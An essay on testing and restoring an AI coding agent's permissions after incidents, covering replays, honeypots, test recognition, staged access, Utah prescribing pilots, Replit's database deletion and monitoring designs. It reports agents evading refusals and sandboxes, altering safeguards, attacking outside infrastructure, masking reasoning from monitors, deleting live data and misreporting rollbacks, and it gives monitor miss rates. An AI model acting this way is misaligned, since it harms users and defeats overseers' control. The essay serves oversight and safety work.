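OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a large test of this kind before the model's release. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce a new one. A simulator supplied the tool results and could run code in a reconstructed workspace to make them more accurate. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user asked for an emergency change to a live product, and Astra altered a safeguard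 that was blocking it. A team deciding whether to return the coding agent's live-product permission would want to know about that run.

OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was by showing a judge model an original run and a simulated one and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart, so the simulation was fairly realistic. But each test covered only one final turn, which is too short to reveal behaviour that builds up over days. An emulated tool also cannot reveal an unknown flaw in the real one. In July, OpenAI's agents found such flaws in real software, and a language model imitating the package service would probably not have reproduced them.

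Having the agent use the real tool on a sandboxed copy of the data or service solves part of this. For the coding agent, the team could set up a private copy of the package index with a few hundred packages, including a tempting one that nobody has reviewed. The download tool then works as it will in service, but no customer receives the result. The copy lacks the live internet's changing content, including pages that strangers have written to mislead agents. The team also has to isolate the copy before the test begins. ExploitGym ran in sandboxes too, but agents could get out through the package service connected to those sandboxes.

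The team has to decide whether the copy should allow or block forbidden actions. Yu and colleagues tested both. Letting an action succeed shows how far the agent will go, while blocking it shows whether the agent will stop, ask or look for another way. Blocking is particularly relevant to restoration because a restricted permission also works by blocking some actions. An approved list of addresses, for example, is only useful if the agent accepts that the others are off limits.

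OpenAI tested how models respond to a refusal by starting runs just after one. In one test, the refusal came from auto-review, a second model that examines risky commands before they run. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something similar again, and Astra never did. In another test, the barrier was part of the working environment, such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these barriers were low-stakes, but 19% is still high for an agent whose permissions depend on such messages. Starting at the refusal saves a lot of computing time, but it doesn't show how often the agent will run into refusals.

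Testers should count attempts as well as completed actions. Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the arithmetic cases when the bank blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of them when it did not. They conclude that outcomes alone understate the risk. The block cannot explain the gap between these two figures, because the 41% comes from the version without one. Counting attempts is still useful, since an attempt that fails in a test may succeed later if the real block is flawed.

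### Replaying the incident

A replay test puts the changed model in a reconstruction of the situation where the earlier version failed. The team restores the files, conversation and tool state from shortly before the failure, then lets the changed model continue from there. The situation actually happened, so nobody can dismiss it as far-fetched.

The replays that OpenAI ran before restoring access to its long-running model, described earlier, were mainly a test of the new monitoring. The model still misbehaved in some of them, and OpenAI wanted to see how much of this the monitoring would catch. It judged the misbehavior that the monitoring missed to be of low severity. In one example, the model tried without good reason to log in to machines that belonged to other employees, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but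 the command timed out. Neither caused harm, but this was partly luck. A team that rates severity by what happened will tend to be more lenient than one that rates it by what the action would have done if it had worked.

The small set of replays also had a more basic weakness, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. Models behave somewhat randomly and the reconstructions were imperfect, so a replay does not always reproduce the misbehaviour. A clean replay may mean that the repair worked, that the model happened to take another path, or that the reconstruction left out whatever triggered the misbehaviour. According to AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, so almost four in five runs were clean without any repair. A team therefore needs to replay the old version first. If it doesn't fail in the reconstruction at something like its original rate, a clean result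 from the new version is very weak evidence that the repair worked. The number of clean runs a team needs also depends on that rate.

Replays are also limited by the small number of serious incidents. Anthropic later searched its records more widely, and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. All four had come from tests built by the same outside partner, so replaying them would cover a narrow range of situations. OpenAI says that doing better on its tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in later use. This is the best argument for building such tests, though it would be stronger with figures.

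### A honeypot built from the Hugging Face breach

A honeypot test can present a similar temptation without recreating the original situation. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI selected some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in the infrastructure around them. Reaching this copy took considerable effort and required attacking a system outside the assigned task. A well-behaved model should leave the copy alone even if its legitimate attempts keep failing.

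OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September 2026 that Sol went after the planted targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort, and OpenAI's launch post gives 48% for what seems to be the same test, perhaps under different settings. The gap between the models is large on any of these figures. Astra solved the assigned task properly in only 1.3% of runs and failed honestly in nearly all the others, which is encouraging because the agents behind the breach rarely gave up on tasks they could not solve.

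Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added cautions to it, including that a zero on this test does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. The test covers two planted services during unusually hard security puzzles. A honeypot can only measure whether a model takes the bait it is offered. The coding agent might leave a planted password alone because using it looks like theft, yet still download an unreviewed package because that looks like routine work.

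### Testing the system that will be used

OpenAI ran both models in the honeypot test without the safeguards that protect its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that adding two of them, the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) that ChatGPT uses in production, could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. From a starting rate like Sol's, a hundredfold drop would leave the model attacking infrastructure in about one run in 180.

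This is a very large effect for a change that leaves the weights alone, though "could" suggests that it is the best case. Other additions to the harness have much smaller effects. Verma and colleagues added a check that examined each tool call before it ran, and unsafe calls fell from 10.6% to 7.7%. Letting the agent revise its plan after a blocked call brought the rate to 7.1%. The share of tasks completed stayed at about 71%, but most of the unsafe calls remained.

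A team therefore needs to test the whole system in the setup it will use. Testing only the bare model may lead the team to withhold a tool that the complete agent would use safely. It is more dangerous to rely on good results from the production harness when running the model with the same tools in a bare test environment. Those results do not apply there, and in July OpenAI's agents got into trouble in a bare environment.

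### Passing only the familiar test

A model trained to fix one failure may learn to avoid that failure and little else. Anthropic's training on artificial honeypots had roughly this result, as described earlier. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to target its new honeypot or to reproduce the breach. It penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks, and it presents the honeypot as a test of whether that training carried over to new situations.

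The system card also reports a test with a simulated message board containing instructions for agents to misbehave, which also resembled the breach. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. On a broader set of workplace tasks, such as handling email and sales records, the rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. In the simulated coding work, serious flags roughly halved, although flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. The improvement was therefore largest in the tests that most resembled the incident, as expected from a narrow repair. But a purely narrow repair would be unlikely to reduce unintended outcomes in email and sales work so much, so Astra probably did become more careful in general.

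AISI then tested Astra on a different version of the same situation, using simulated security puzzles that were difficult, where internet access appeared to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models emulated all the tools, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as creating fake identities to get harmful code accepted into someone else's project. According to AISI's summary, Astra took such actions more often than previous OpenAI models. The developer's test and AISI's test were about equally close to the original breach, but the score of zero on the developer's test did not predict the result on AISI's.

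When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. The change is easy to make and very effective, and the coding agent's instructions should name the addresses it may use. But the 0.4% rate applies only with the explicit instruction. An agent that passed its tests with a clear rule may behave quite differently if somebody later shortens the prompt.

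### Recognising the test

The other main objection is that a model may realise it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's card compares this to a model having seen the test questions during training. It reports that in the honeypot test, Astra often reasoned about how the task was set up, mostly about whether it had been made impossible on purpose.

The most useful evidence on this point comes from AISI (2026), which rebuilt its own July incident as a simulation, ran Mythos 5 and other models in it, and published the results in October. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The training may have improved, the models may have become better at spotting a simulation, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its own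 assessment on the same day and that it and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. A count of attacks alone cannot separate the two explanations.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes everything around it is fake may do things it would not do to real people. Mythos 5 could naturally be defended on these grounds, since it often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model's grounds for this conclusion were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that nobody real was involved may therefore have been partly an excuse. The researchers saw similar results with models from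 other companies.

They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in one. This seems right. If the coding agent writes "this is probably a test" and then downloads the forbidden package, the failure counts, because the agent may write the same thing in a real session. The team learns much less if the agent writes this and leaves the package alone. AISI's results for Astra are harder to interpret, because Astra sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has good reason to think the target is fake, the 12% would be weaker evidence about real use. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the findings.

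### Making recognition matter less

The simplest check is to leave out the runs in which the model mentioned a test and see whether the result changes. OpenAI did this with its simulated coding work, where Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. Without those runs, Astra's serious flags were about 57% lower than Sol's, compared with 53% in the full set, so open suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. But this method only removes runs in which the model writes down its suspicion, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If such a model doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that it didn't notice one.

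Testers can also make the test harder to recognise. In November 2025 AISI described software that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models run in this software were much less likely to consider that they might be in a test than when run in the general-purpose tool it was built on. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test whether four leading models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed case, and the models could not reliably tell the test runs from real deployment. In a related post on 297 such scenarios, AISI still advises caution, partly because the models may have been aware of being tested and partly because the scenarios covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

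Making a test realistic takes work, because small traces can reveal that it is a test. In another AISI experiment, an agent inside a sandbox worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite countermeasures. A company testing its own coding agent has an advantage because it can copy a real project, including untidy folders and half-finished tasks, and doesn't have to invent a plausible employer. A replay of an incident has the same advantage, as long as the folder names don't reveal that it is a replay.

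The third remedy is held-out variants, which help with both objections. OpenAI wrote its auto-review and access-denied tests after Astra had finished training, so the training could not have targeted them. AISI's test went further because people outside the company designed it, and it found a problem that the company's own honeypot had missed. For the coding agent, the held-out tasks could include ten or twenty versions of the package problem, each changing one thing. In one, the project's own documentation recommends the forbidden package. In another, the instructions don't mention approved addresses. In a third, the failing test cannot pass, so the only correct result is to stop and report it. Some versions should come first in a session and others after a day of work.

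If the agent fails only when the instructions leave out the approved addresses, the team must run a new test whenever someone edits the file that lists them. If it fails in several unrelated versions of the test, the repair was too narrow, and the team has to go back to the diagnosis. Any versions the team uses to guide the next repair are no longer held out, so somebody has to write new ones before the next attempt.

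## The order in which permissions return

If the repaired coding agent passes its replay and its held-out tests, its developer has to decide which permissions to return first. Returning them in stages is slower than returning them all at once, but it lets the team find mistakes while they can do little damage. An agent that passes several hundred tests may still fail in rare cases, and a failure does far more damage in the live product than in a sandbox.

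### Choosing what comes first

Four principles cover most cases. Permissions for actions that the team can undo return before permissions for actions that it can't. Permissions limited to a small area, such as one internal project, return before those that affect every customer. Permissions whose use is easy to observe return before those whose use is hard to see. A person approves each use of a permission at first, and the agent acts alone only later.

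Whether the team can undo an action depends partly on what it has prepared. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, points out that nobody can unsend an email once the wrong person has read it, but a deleted file can be recovered if a backup exists. A team can therefore return a permission earlier if it first builds a way to reverse the actions that the permission allows, such as versioned data or backups that the agent can't write to. Reversing an action should not depend on the agent. Vanlightly describes a case in which a user asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to put them back, it looked for them in the folder that it had failed to create.

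The principles often conflict. Changing a setting on the live product may affect every customer but take seconds to reverse, while deleting one customer's order history affects only that customer but is permanent. Running code in a sandbox is easy to undo, because the team can throw the sandbox away, but hard to observe, because a program may do thousands of things before it returns a result. Reading files, which looks like the mildest permission, leaves few traces, and a leaked customer record can't be made secret again.

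Human approval works less well as the number of requests grows, because reviewers get tired. At two minutes each, 1,000 requests take about 33 hours to review. Approval is most useful for rare, consequential actions, while a tight sandbox is usually better for frequent, minor ones.

When the principles conflict, it helps to estimate how much damage a failure would do before somebody noticed and reversed it. Suppose a faulty release costs $200 a minute. If the team notices after ten minutes and needs five more to undo it, the loss is $3,000. If nobody notices for twelve hours, it is about $144,000. The reach of the permission determines how fast the loss grows, and the loss continues until the team has noticed and undone the failure. Any damage the team can't undo adds to the total. The estimate will be rough, but it lets the team compare a small irreversible action with a large reversible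 one.

The order also depends on the incident. Permission to download packages from a short list of approved addresses would normally return fairly early. But this agent misused its internet access, so downloads should wait until the team has watched it write and run code without them. OpenAI also restored code execution early in its restart after the Hugging Face breach.

### Permissions in combination

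Ranking permissions one at a time is not enough, because permissions interact. Suppose the coding agent may run code in a sandbox with no internet connection, and the sandbox can reach a package service that fetches software from the internet on request. Together these can give the agent internet access, though neither appears to, because a program in the sandbox can send requests to the service, which can send requests to the outside world. The service's own rules are then the only barrier, and in July OpenAI's agents got past such a barrier.

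To find these combinations, the team can draw a map with the agent at the centre. It draws an arrow from the agent to everything the agent can act on, then from each of those things to whatever it can act on in turn. Everything that the arrows lead to is potentially within the agent's reach, whatever the permission list says. For the coding agent, three combinations deserve particular attention:

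| Permissions or connections | What they can amount to | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Run code, plus a package service with its own internet connection | Internet access | An offline copy of the approved packages |
| Write files, plus a job that releases the project folder every night | Changing the live product | A person moves finished work into the release folder |
| Write files, plus rule files kept in the same folder | Changing its own instructions | Rule files that the agent can read but not edit |

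The nightly release job is easy to miss because somebody may have set it up years before the agent was deployed. A second agent can also complete a route. If one agent is allowed to browse the internet, another is allowed to change the live product, and both use the same folder, a stranger's instructions on a web page could reach the product through that folder.

Five permissions form 32 possible sets, so testing all of them is rarely practical. The team only needs to test the sets it plans to use, and it can avoid dangerous combinations by removing one permission when it restores another. For instance, the agent could have permission to download files in one session and to access customer records in another, as long as nothing carries over between the sessions.

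The map also has to allow for barriers that fail. For this purpose, OpenAI added network controls, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that a program keeps even when it doesn't need it. A team can check its own map by assuming that one barrier has failed and seeing what the agent could then reach. If a single failure connects the sandbox to the live product, the agent is not ready to run code in the sandbox, even if its tests went well.

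### What a clean record can justify

Once the order is settled, the team has to decide how much evidence each step needs. Suppose the agent fails with probability *p* each time it takes some kind of action, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*

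By the statistical rule of three, 100 clean runs put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, and 500 clean runs lower it to about 0.6%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. If it were above the bound, a test of that length would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on what a failure costs and how often the agent will have the chance to fail. Say the coding agent will take 1,000 actions in the next stage and the team accepts an expected loss of at most $500. The clean runs it needs are then:

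clean runs = 3 × actions in the stage × cost of one failure ÷ loss limit

| Cost of one failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

A team can complete 300 runs in a few days of automated testing, but collecting 600,000 actions from ordinary use would take 50 years at 1,000 a month. Simulation is faster, but even OpenAI's test of Astra on 54,218 past coding tasks had less than a tenth of the required number, and not all of its runs were clean. A team therefore can't justify returning the most dangerous permissions on the basis of clean runs alone.

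The other quantities in the formula are easier to change. Suppose a bad release to the live product would cost $100,000. If each release goes to 1% of customers first and the team has a tested way to reverse it, the loss might fall to $1,000. If the agent is also limited to 20 releases in the stage instead of 1,000, the requirement drops to 3 × 20 × $1,000 ÷ $500, or 120 clean runs. A person who approves each release and stops 90% of the bad ones would cut this to 12 runs, but the 90% is an estimate, so relying on such a short test would be rash. The team can check the estimate by planting bad requests among the real ones. By the same rule of three, a reviewer who catches all 30 planted requests probably misses at most about 10% of bad requests, provided the planted ones are as hard to spot as real bad ones.

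Permissions with the same expected loss can also differ in how bad a single failure would be. A 0.5% chance of losing $100,000 has the same expected loss as ten failures of $50 each, but a small company might survive only the ten small failures. For leaked medical records or an attack on another company, there may be no honest way to put a dollar figure on the harm, and the people harmed never agreed to the limit. The team should return permissions that risk such harm only if a barrier makes the failure very difficult.

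### When the calculation fails

The formula holds only if the monitor detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*, and the $50 case needs 600 runs instead of 300. This is one practical reason to return easily observed permissions first, since the same number of clean runs gives a lower bound when failures are easier to detect. A single detected failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need about 475 runs instead of 300. It should decide on that longer test in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding runs after each failure until the numbers look acceptable.

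Dependent runs are a more common problem. Suppose the 500 runs come from 25 projects, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on the project. The team then has only 25 independent tests, so the bound is about 11% instead of 0.6%. Repeating one task 500 times can reveal random variation in the model, but not how it behaves on other tasks. Actions within a session are also linked. After the Gemini agent made one mistake about a folder, every later command repeated the damage.

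The risk is harder to estimate when conditions change. If only one run in 20 involved a tempting package that nobody had reviewed, 500 clean runs contain just 25 relevant tests. The 0.6% bound is still valid for work where such packages come up equally rarely, but it doesn't apply to a new project where every session involves choosing packages.

The calculation fails if the agent behaves well only while the stakes are low. This could happen because the model recognises tests, or because of ordinary pressure, such as a user insisting that a failing release be fixed within the hour. In either case, thousands of clean low-stakes runs provide no evidence about how the agent will behave in high-stakes ones. Honeypots with apparently high stakes help somewhat, as long as the model treats them as real. Approval and reversibility are more dependable because they don't assume that past behaviour will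 continue.

A modification resets the count of clean runs for every result that depends on the changed part. If a developer retrains its agent every month and the agent takes 1,000 actions a month, the current version never has more than 1,000 clean runs. With the same loss limit, these would justify only permissions whose failures cost up to about $167. Earlier runs still provide weak evidence, or somewhat stronger evidence if the change was small, but the formula doesn't specify how much weight to give them. A team that updates its agent often will therefore find it hard to justify wide permissions unless it can run large tests after every update.

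### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has published some of the most specific schedules for widening an AI system's authority. They cover permissions granted for the first time rather than restored, but the ordering problem is similar. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan, which starts with two physicians approving every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a sample of cases and every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

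Accounts of the reviews differ. According to ABC News, the second-stage reviews happen at least weekly and the later sample covers 10% of each month's prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The requirements for moving to the next stage are clearer. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, and moving on requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

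Requiring all three is sensible because each covers a weakness in the others. If no serious events occur in the first stage, that is evidence about the AI and two physicians working together, since the physicians can stop a bad prescription before the patient sees it. The agreement rate gives the state better evidence about the AI alone, though 95 agreements out of 100 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Even if 500 patients had no serious events, the upper bound on the rate of such events would be 0.6%, or about one patient in 170, which would be unacceptable for a widely used acne treatment.

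The better argument for the pilot is that its failures should be fairly mild. The AI offers only topical treatments and excludes severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that it can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prevents the company from using the waiver for services outside its plan, and all parties must agree in writing to any amendment to the plan. Acne creams generally work over weeks, so a physician who finds a poor choice a few days later can still change the treatment. Reviewing the coding agent's live releases a few days later would be much less useful.

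Two earlier pilots for prescription refills started with longer periods of full review:

| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, refills | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals a month | No figure in the review plan |
| Legion Health, refills | First 250 renewals | Next 1,000 renewals | Random monthly checks | Over 98%, then over 99% |
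| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Every case, up to 500 patients | A sample, plus side effects and referrals | 95% |

The Doctronic figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and Legion's from PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Nolla's schedule is the shortest, even though writing a new prescription sounds like a bigger step than renewing an old one. The order makes more sense when judged by how much harm a mistake could do. Doctronic covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric ones, and a mistake with some of these could be far more harmful than the wrong acne cream.

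Doctronic's early results show why a gate should define its measure precisely. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in its first stage seven months after the partnership began. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first disagreed, and in total at least one physician approved 97% of the renewals. Under a 95% gate like Nolla's, the system would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. It would fail Legion's first gate on either. Both figures are reasonable summaries, but a company that chose between them after seeing the data could pick the one that passes.

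The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, updated about three months into the pilot, says that the company rated the disagreements reported by then as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Doctors also considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. This might well help patients, but it would modify the behaviour that the first stage measures, so the agreement rate on approvals would need to be measured again.

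### Replit's changes after a deleted database

In July 2025, an AI agent that the company Replit offers for building and running software deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). The German technology site Heise reported that the app was a demonstration, but that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work (*Artificial intelligence*).

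Heise reports that Replit used one database for previews, testing and production at the time. The agent's permission to change test data therefore also let it destroy live data, which makes it a combined permission of the kind described earlier. Lemkin told the agent to leave everything alone, but it could still destroy live data because nothing outside the model enforced his instruction.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback and a "planning-only" mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. None of these changes requires the model to behave better. If the agent makes the same mistake in a separate development database, the user loses only test data. Planning-only mode is also a useful first stage when restoring permissions, because the team can see what the agent would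 do before it can do it.

Replit then gave new apps separate databases and required developers to move changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. This left a person in charge of the most dangerous step. Replit planned to have the agent help with these moves later, which would make them easier but give the agent some influence over them again.

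Replit's documentation now describes production and development databases that run on separate infrastructure, and its database tool opens the production copy in read-only mode. The company still warns that some database changes need careful planning to avoid downtime or lost data. Separation protects live data while the agent experiments, but someone can still approve a faulty change and move it to production. In the loss calculation, Replit reduced the loss from most failures, while Utah mainly measured how often failures happened. For a coding agent, reducing the loss is probably more useful, because it doesn't depend on a long test record that the next model update would reset.

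### A schedule for the coding agent

The table below is an illustration, and a real team would have to estimate its own costs. It uses the same loss limit of $500 per stage. Each stage adds to the one before, except where it removes something.

| Stage | Permissions | Oversight | Gate to the next stage | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Read copies of three internal projects, without customer records | The agent proposes changes and a person makes them | Clean replay and held-out tests; 300 varied sandbox tasks with no failure | A proposal would bypass a rule or a test |
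| 2. Sandbox | Write files and run code in a disposable sandbox with no package service | Software logs every tool call; a person reviews work before it leaves | 60 varied package tasks on an isolated copy with no unsafe request; reviewers catch 30 of 30 planted requests | The agent tries to reach anything outside the sandbox |
| 3. Downloads | Fetch packages from two approved addresses; at most 100 new packages | A person approves each new package | 30 days with no unreviewed download and no unsafe request | One unreviewed download, or contact with any other address |
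| 4. Rehearsal | Release to a private copy of the live product; no downloads in these sessions | A person reviews every release | 120 varied releases with no unsafe change; two rollbacks in under five minutes | The agent alters a safeguard or a release rule |
| 5. Live product | At most 20 releases, each to 1% of customers first; no access to customer records and no deleting data | Signed test, review and scan results, plus a person's approval each time | None; approval remains | An unsafe release, a failed rollback or a missing signature |

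The figure of 300 tasks before stage 2 is based on an assumed 1,000 sandbox actions and a cost of $50 per failure. The figure of 60 package tasks is based on an assumed 100 requests, a cost of $1,000 per bad package and a reviewer who stops nine in ten bad packages. The figure of 120 rehearsals comes from the earlier calculation for 20 live releases. It deliberately leaves out the benefit of approval to provide extra margin, because a copy of the product never behaves exactly like the original.

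Stage 4 lets the agent release code but removes internet access from the release sessions, because an agent that could download new code and release it in the same session could repeat the original incident. The rollback drills belong in the gate because the $1,000 estimate depends on them. If a rollback turns out to take an hour, the team has to recalculate the number of rehearsals.

The table shows no realistic way for the model to earn unsupervised access to the live product, so there is no gate after stage 5. The team could reconsider if failures did much less damage, for example if it limited some releases to wording changes that it could reverse in seconds. It could then drop the approval requirement for those releases only.

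If the developer changes the agent partway through, the agent goes back to the earliest stage whose entry gate depended on the changed part. A new rule about packages would send it back to stage 2 to repeat the package tasks, and new weights would send it back to stage 1.

This schedule is too slow for a team that wants its network access back by Monday, because Stage 3 alone takes a month and comes after the package tests. But the team may only need one missing library, which a colleague can review and copy into the sandbox the same day.

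## Monitoring restored access and withdrawing it again

Every stage in the coding agent's schedule depends on the team being able to take a permission back before a failure does much damage. The clean runs required at each gate only put an upper limit on how often the agent fails, so a team that goes ahead should expect some failures. The damage from each failure depends on how long the agent keeps the permission afterwards. If withdrawing network access takes a day, limiting that access to three internal projects is less cautious than it looks, because the agent could send out everything in those projects before the access ends.

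### Four times

The delay has four parts:

- **detect:** from the first bad action until the monitor flags it
- **alert:** from the flag until somebody who can act on it starts looking
- **decide:** from then until somebody orders a stop
- **stop:** from the order until the agent can no longer act

Together, these delays must be shorter than the time the agent needs, after its first bad action, to do something irreversible. Measuring each delay separately helps because they need different fixes. For example, a better detector is little use if the on-call engineer doesn't respond to the alert.

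The time available to withdraw access before harm occurs varies widely. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so a response that took several hours would still have prevented the breach. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour getting past its sandbox before it published its contest entry, so a response would have had to come within that hour. OpenAI also found that, during the Hugging Face breach, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

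Agents also take many actions in a short time. Fortune reported that Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions". Spread evenly over the three days of the breach, 20,000 actions would be about 280 an hour.

For the coding agent, rough estimates might look like this:

| Permission | Time until harm is irreversible | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Write files in a disposable sandbox | No limit, as long as the sandbox holds | Review before work leaves the sandbox |
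| Download packages | Minutes, once a package's code runs | Approval beforehand, or an automatic stop |
| Release to 1% of customers | Minutes to hours | Automatic rollback, or a person who responds quickly |
| Delete live data that has no backup | About a second | A block before the action |

A monitor that waits for a person cannot help with the last row. Monitoring can support returning a permission only where the harm is slow enough to stop in time, and the team should determine whether it is before relying on monitoring.

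### OpenAI's monitoring design

The monitoring that OpenAI described in August starts with classifiers that need little computing power and inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. These pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each step and examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four automated layers (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation), followed by a human response.

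OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. Monitoring in layers saves computing power, as an invented example shows. Suppose the lightweight detector runs on everything, adds 2% to the computing power used, and passes 3% of the activity to a reviewer that uses six times as much computing power as the activity it reads. The reviewer then adds 18%, for a total of 20%. Running the reviewer on everything would add 600%.

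The drawback is that later layers only check the sessions that earlier ones pass on. If the first detector misses 20% of the bad sessions and the reviewer wrongly clears 10% of the rest, the system catches at most 72%, however good the later investigators are. To save money, a team may monitor only a sample of sessions. Sampling works for estimating how often something common happens, but a team that monitors one session in ten has at most a 10% chance of catching a single disastrous one.

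OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule changes what happens when people are unsure. After the message-board alert of 27 June, on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. If that alert had been in the most severe class, the new rule would have required a pause, because the alert was real. The rule doesn't cover less severe alerts, so its effect depends on how the system grades each alert. Thirty minutes is also a long time for some permissions. The agent with the six-minute deadline could have finished within the time the rule allows responders.

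### Monitoring whole sessions

Some misbehaviour is hard to see in any single action. The coding agent might have permission to read a settings file, write a script and run it, but use a colleague's password from the file in the process. OpenAI adopted trajectory monitoring for its long-running model because of cases like this, where each step looks acceptable but the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The monitor examines the actions together to identify what they are working toward.

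Trajectory monitoring usually detects trouble later than a check on each action does, because a pattern takes several steps to appear. It therefore works best alongside such checks. The monitor makes up for some of the delay by pausing the session and then letting the user decide whether to continue.

If the agent is paused first, the time spent deciding what to do no longer adds to the time it has to do damage. If the user is at lunch for an hour, the team loses an hour of work, but the agent can't do more damage during that hour. I expect most teams would gain more from pausing first than from a faster on-call rota.

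One weakness of leaving the decision to users is that they want the task finished. They also see only their own session, and nobody looking at one session in July would have seen how many agents shared the message board. For a newly restored permission, users could clear minor pauses themselves, while someone outside the project handles anything that resembles the original incident. A team that tunes its monitor to interrupt people less, as OpenAI did, has to measure the detection rate again.

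### The stop that failed on 20 September

The escape of 20 September shows that fast detection achieves little when the later steps fail. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) gives the timings from OpenAI's incident report, and TechSpot reports the same ones. The right-hand column lists OpenAI's published aims, including a stopping time that it announced only in November.

| Time | 20 September | OpenAI's published aim |
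|---|---|---|
| Detect | Up to 15 minutes | No figure |
| Alert | 3 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
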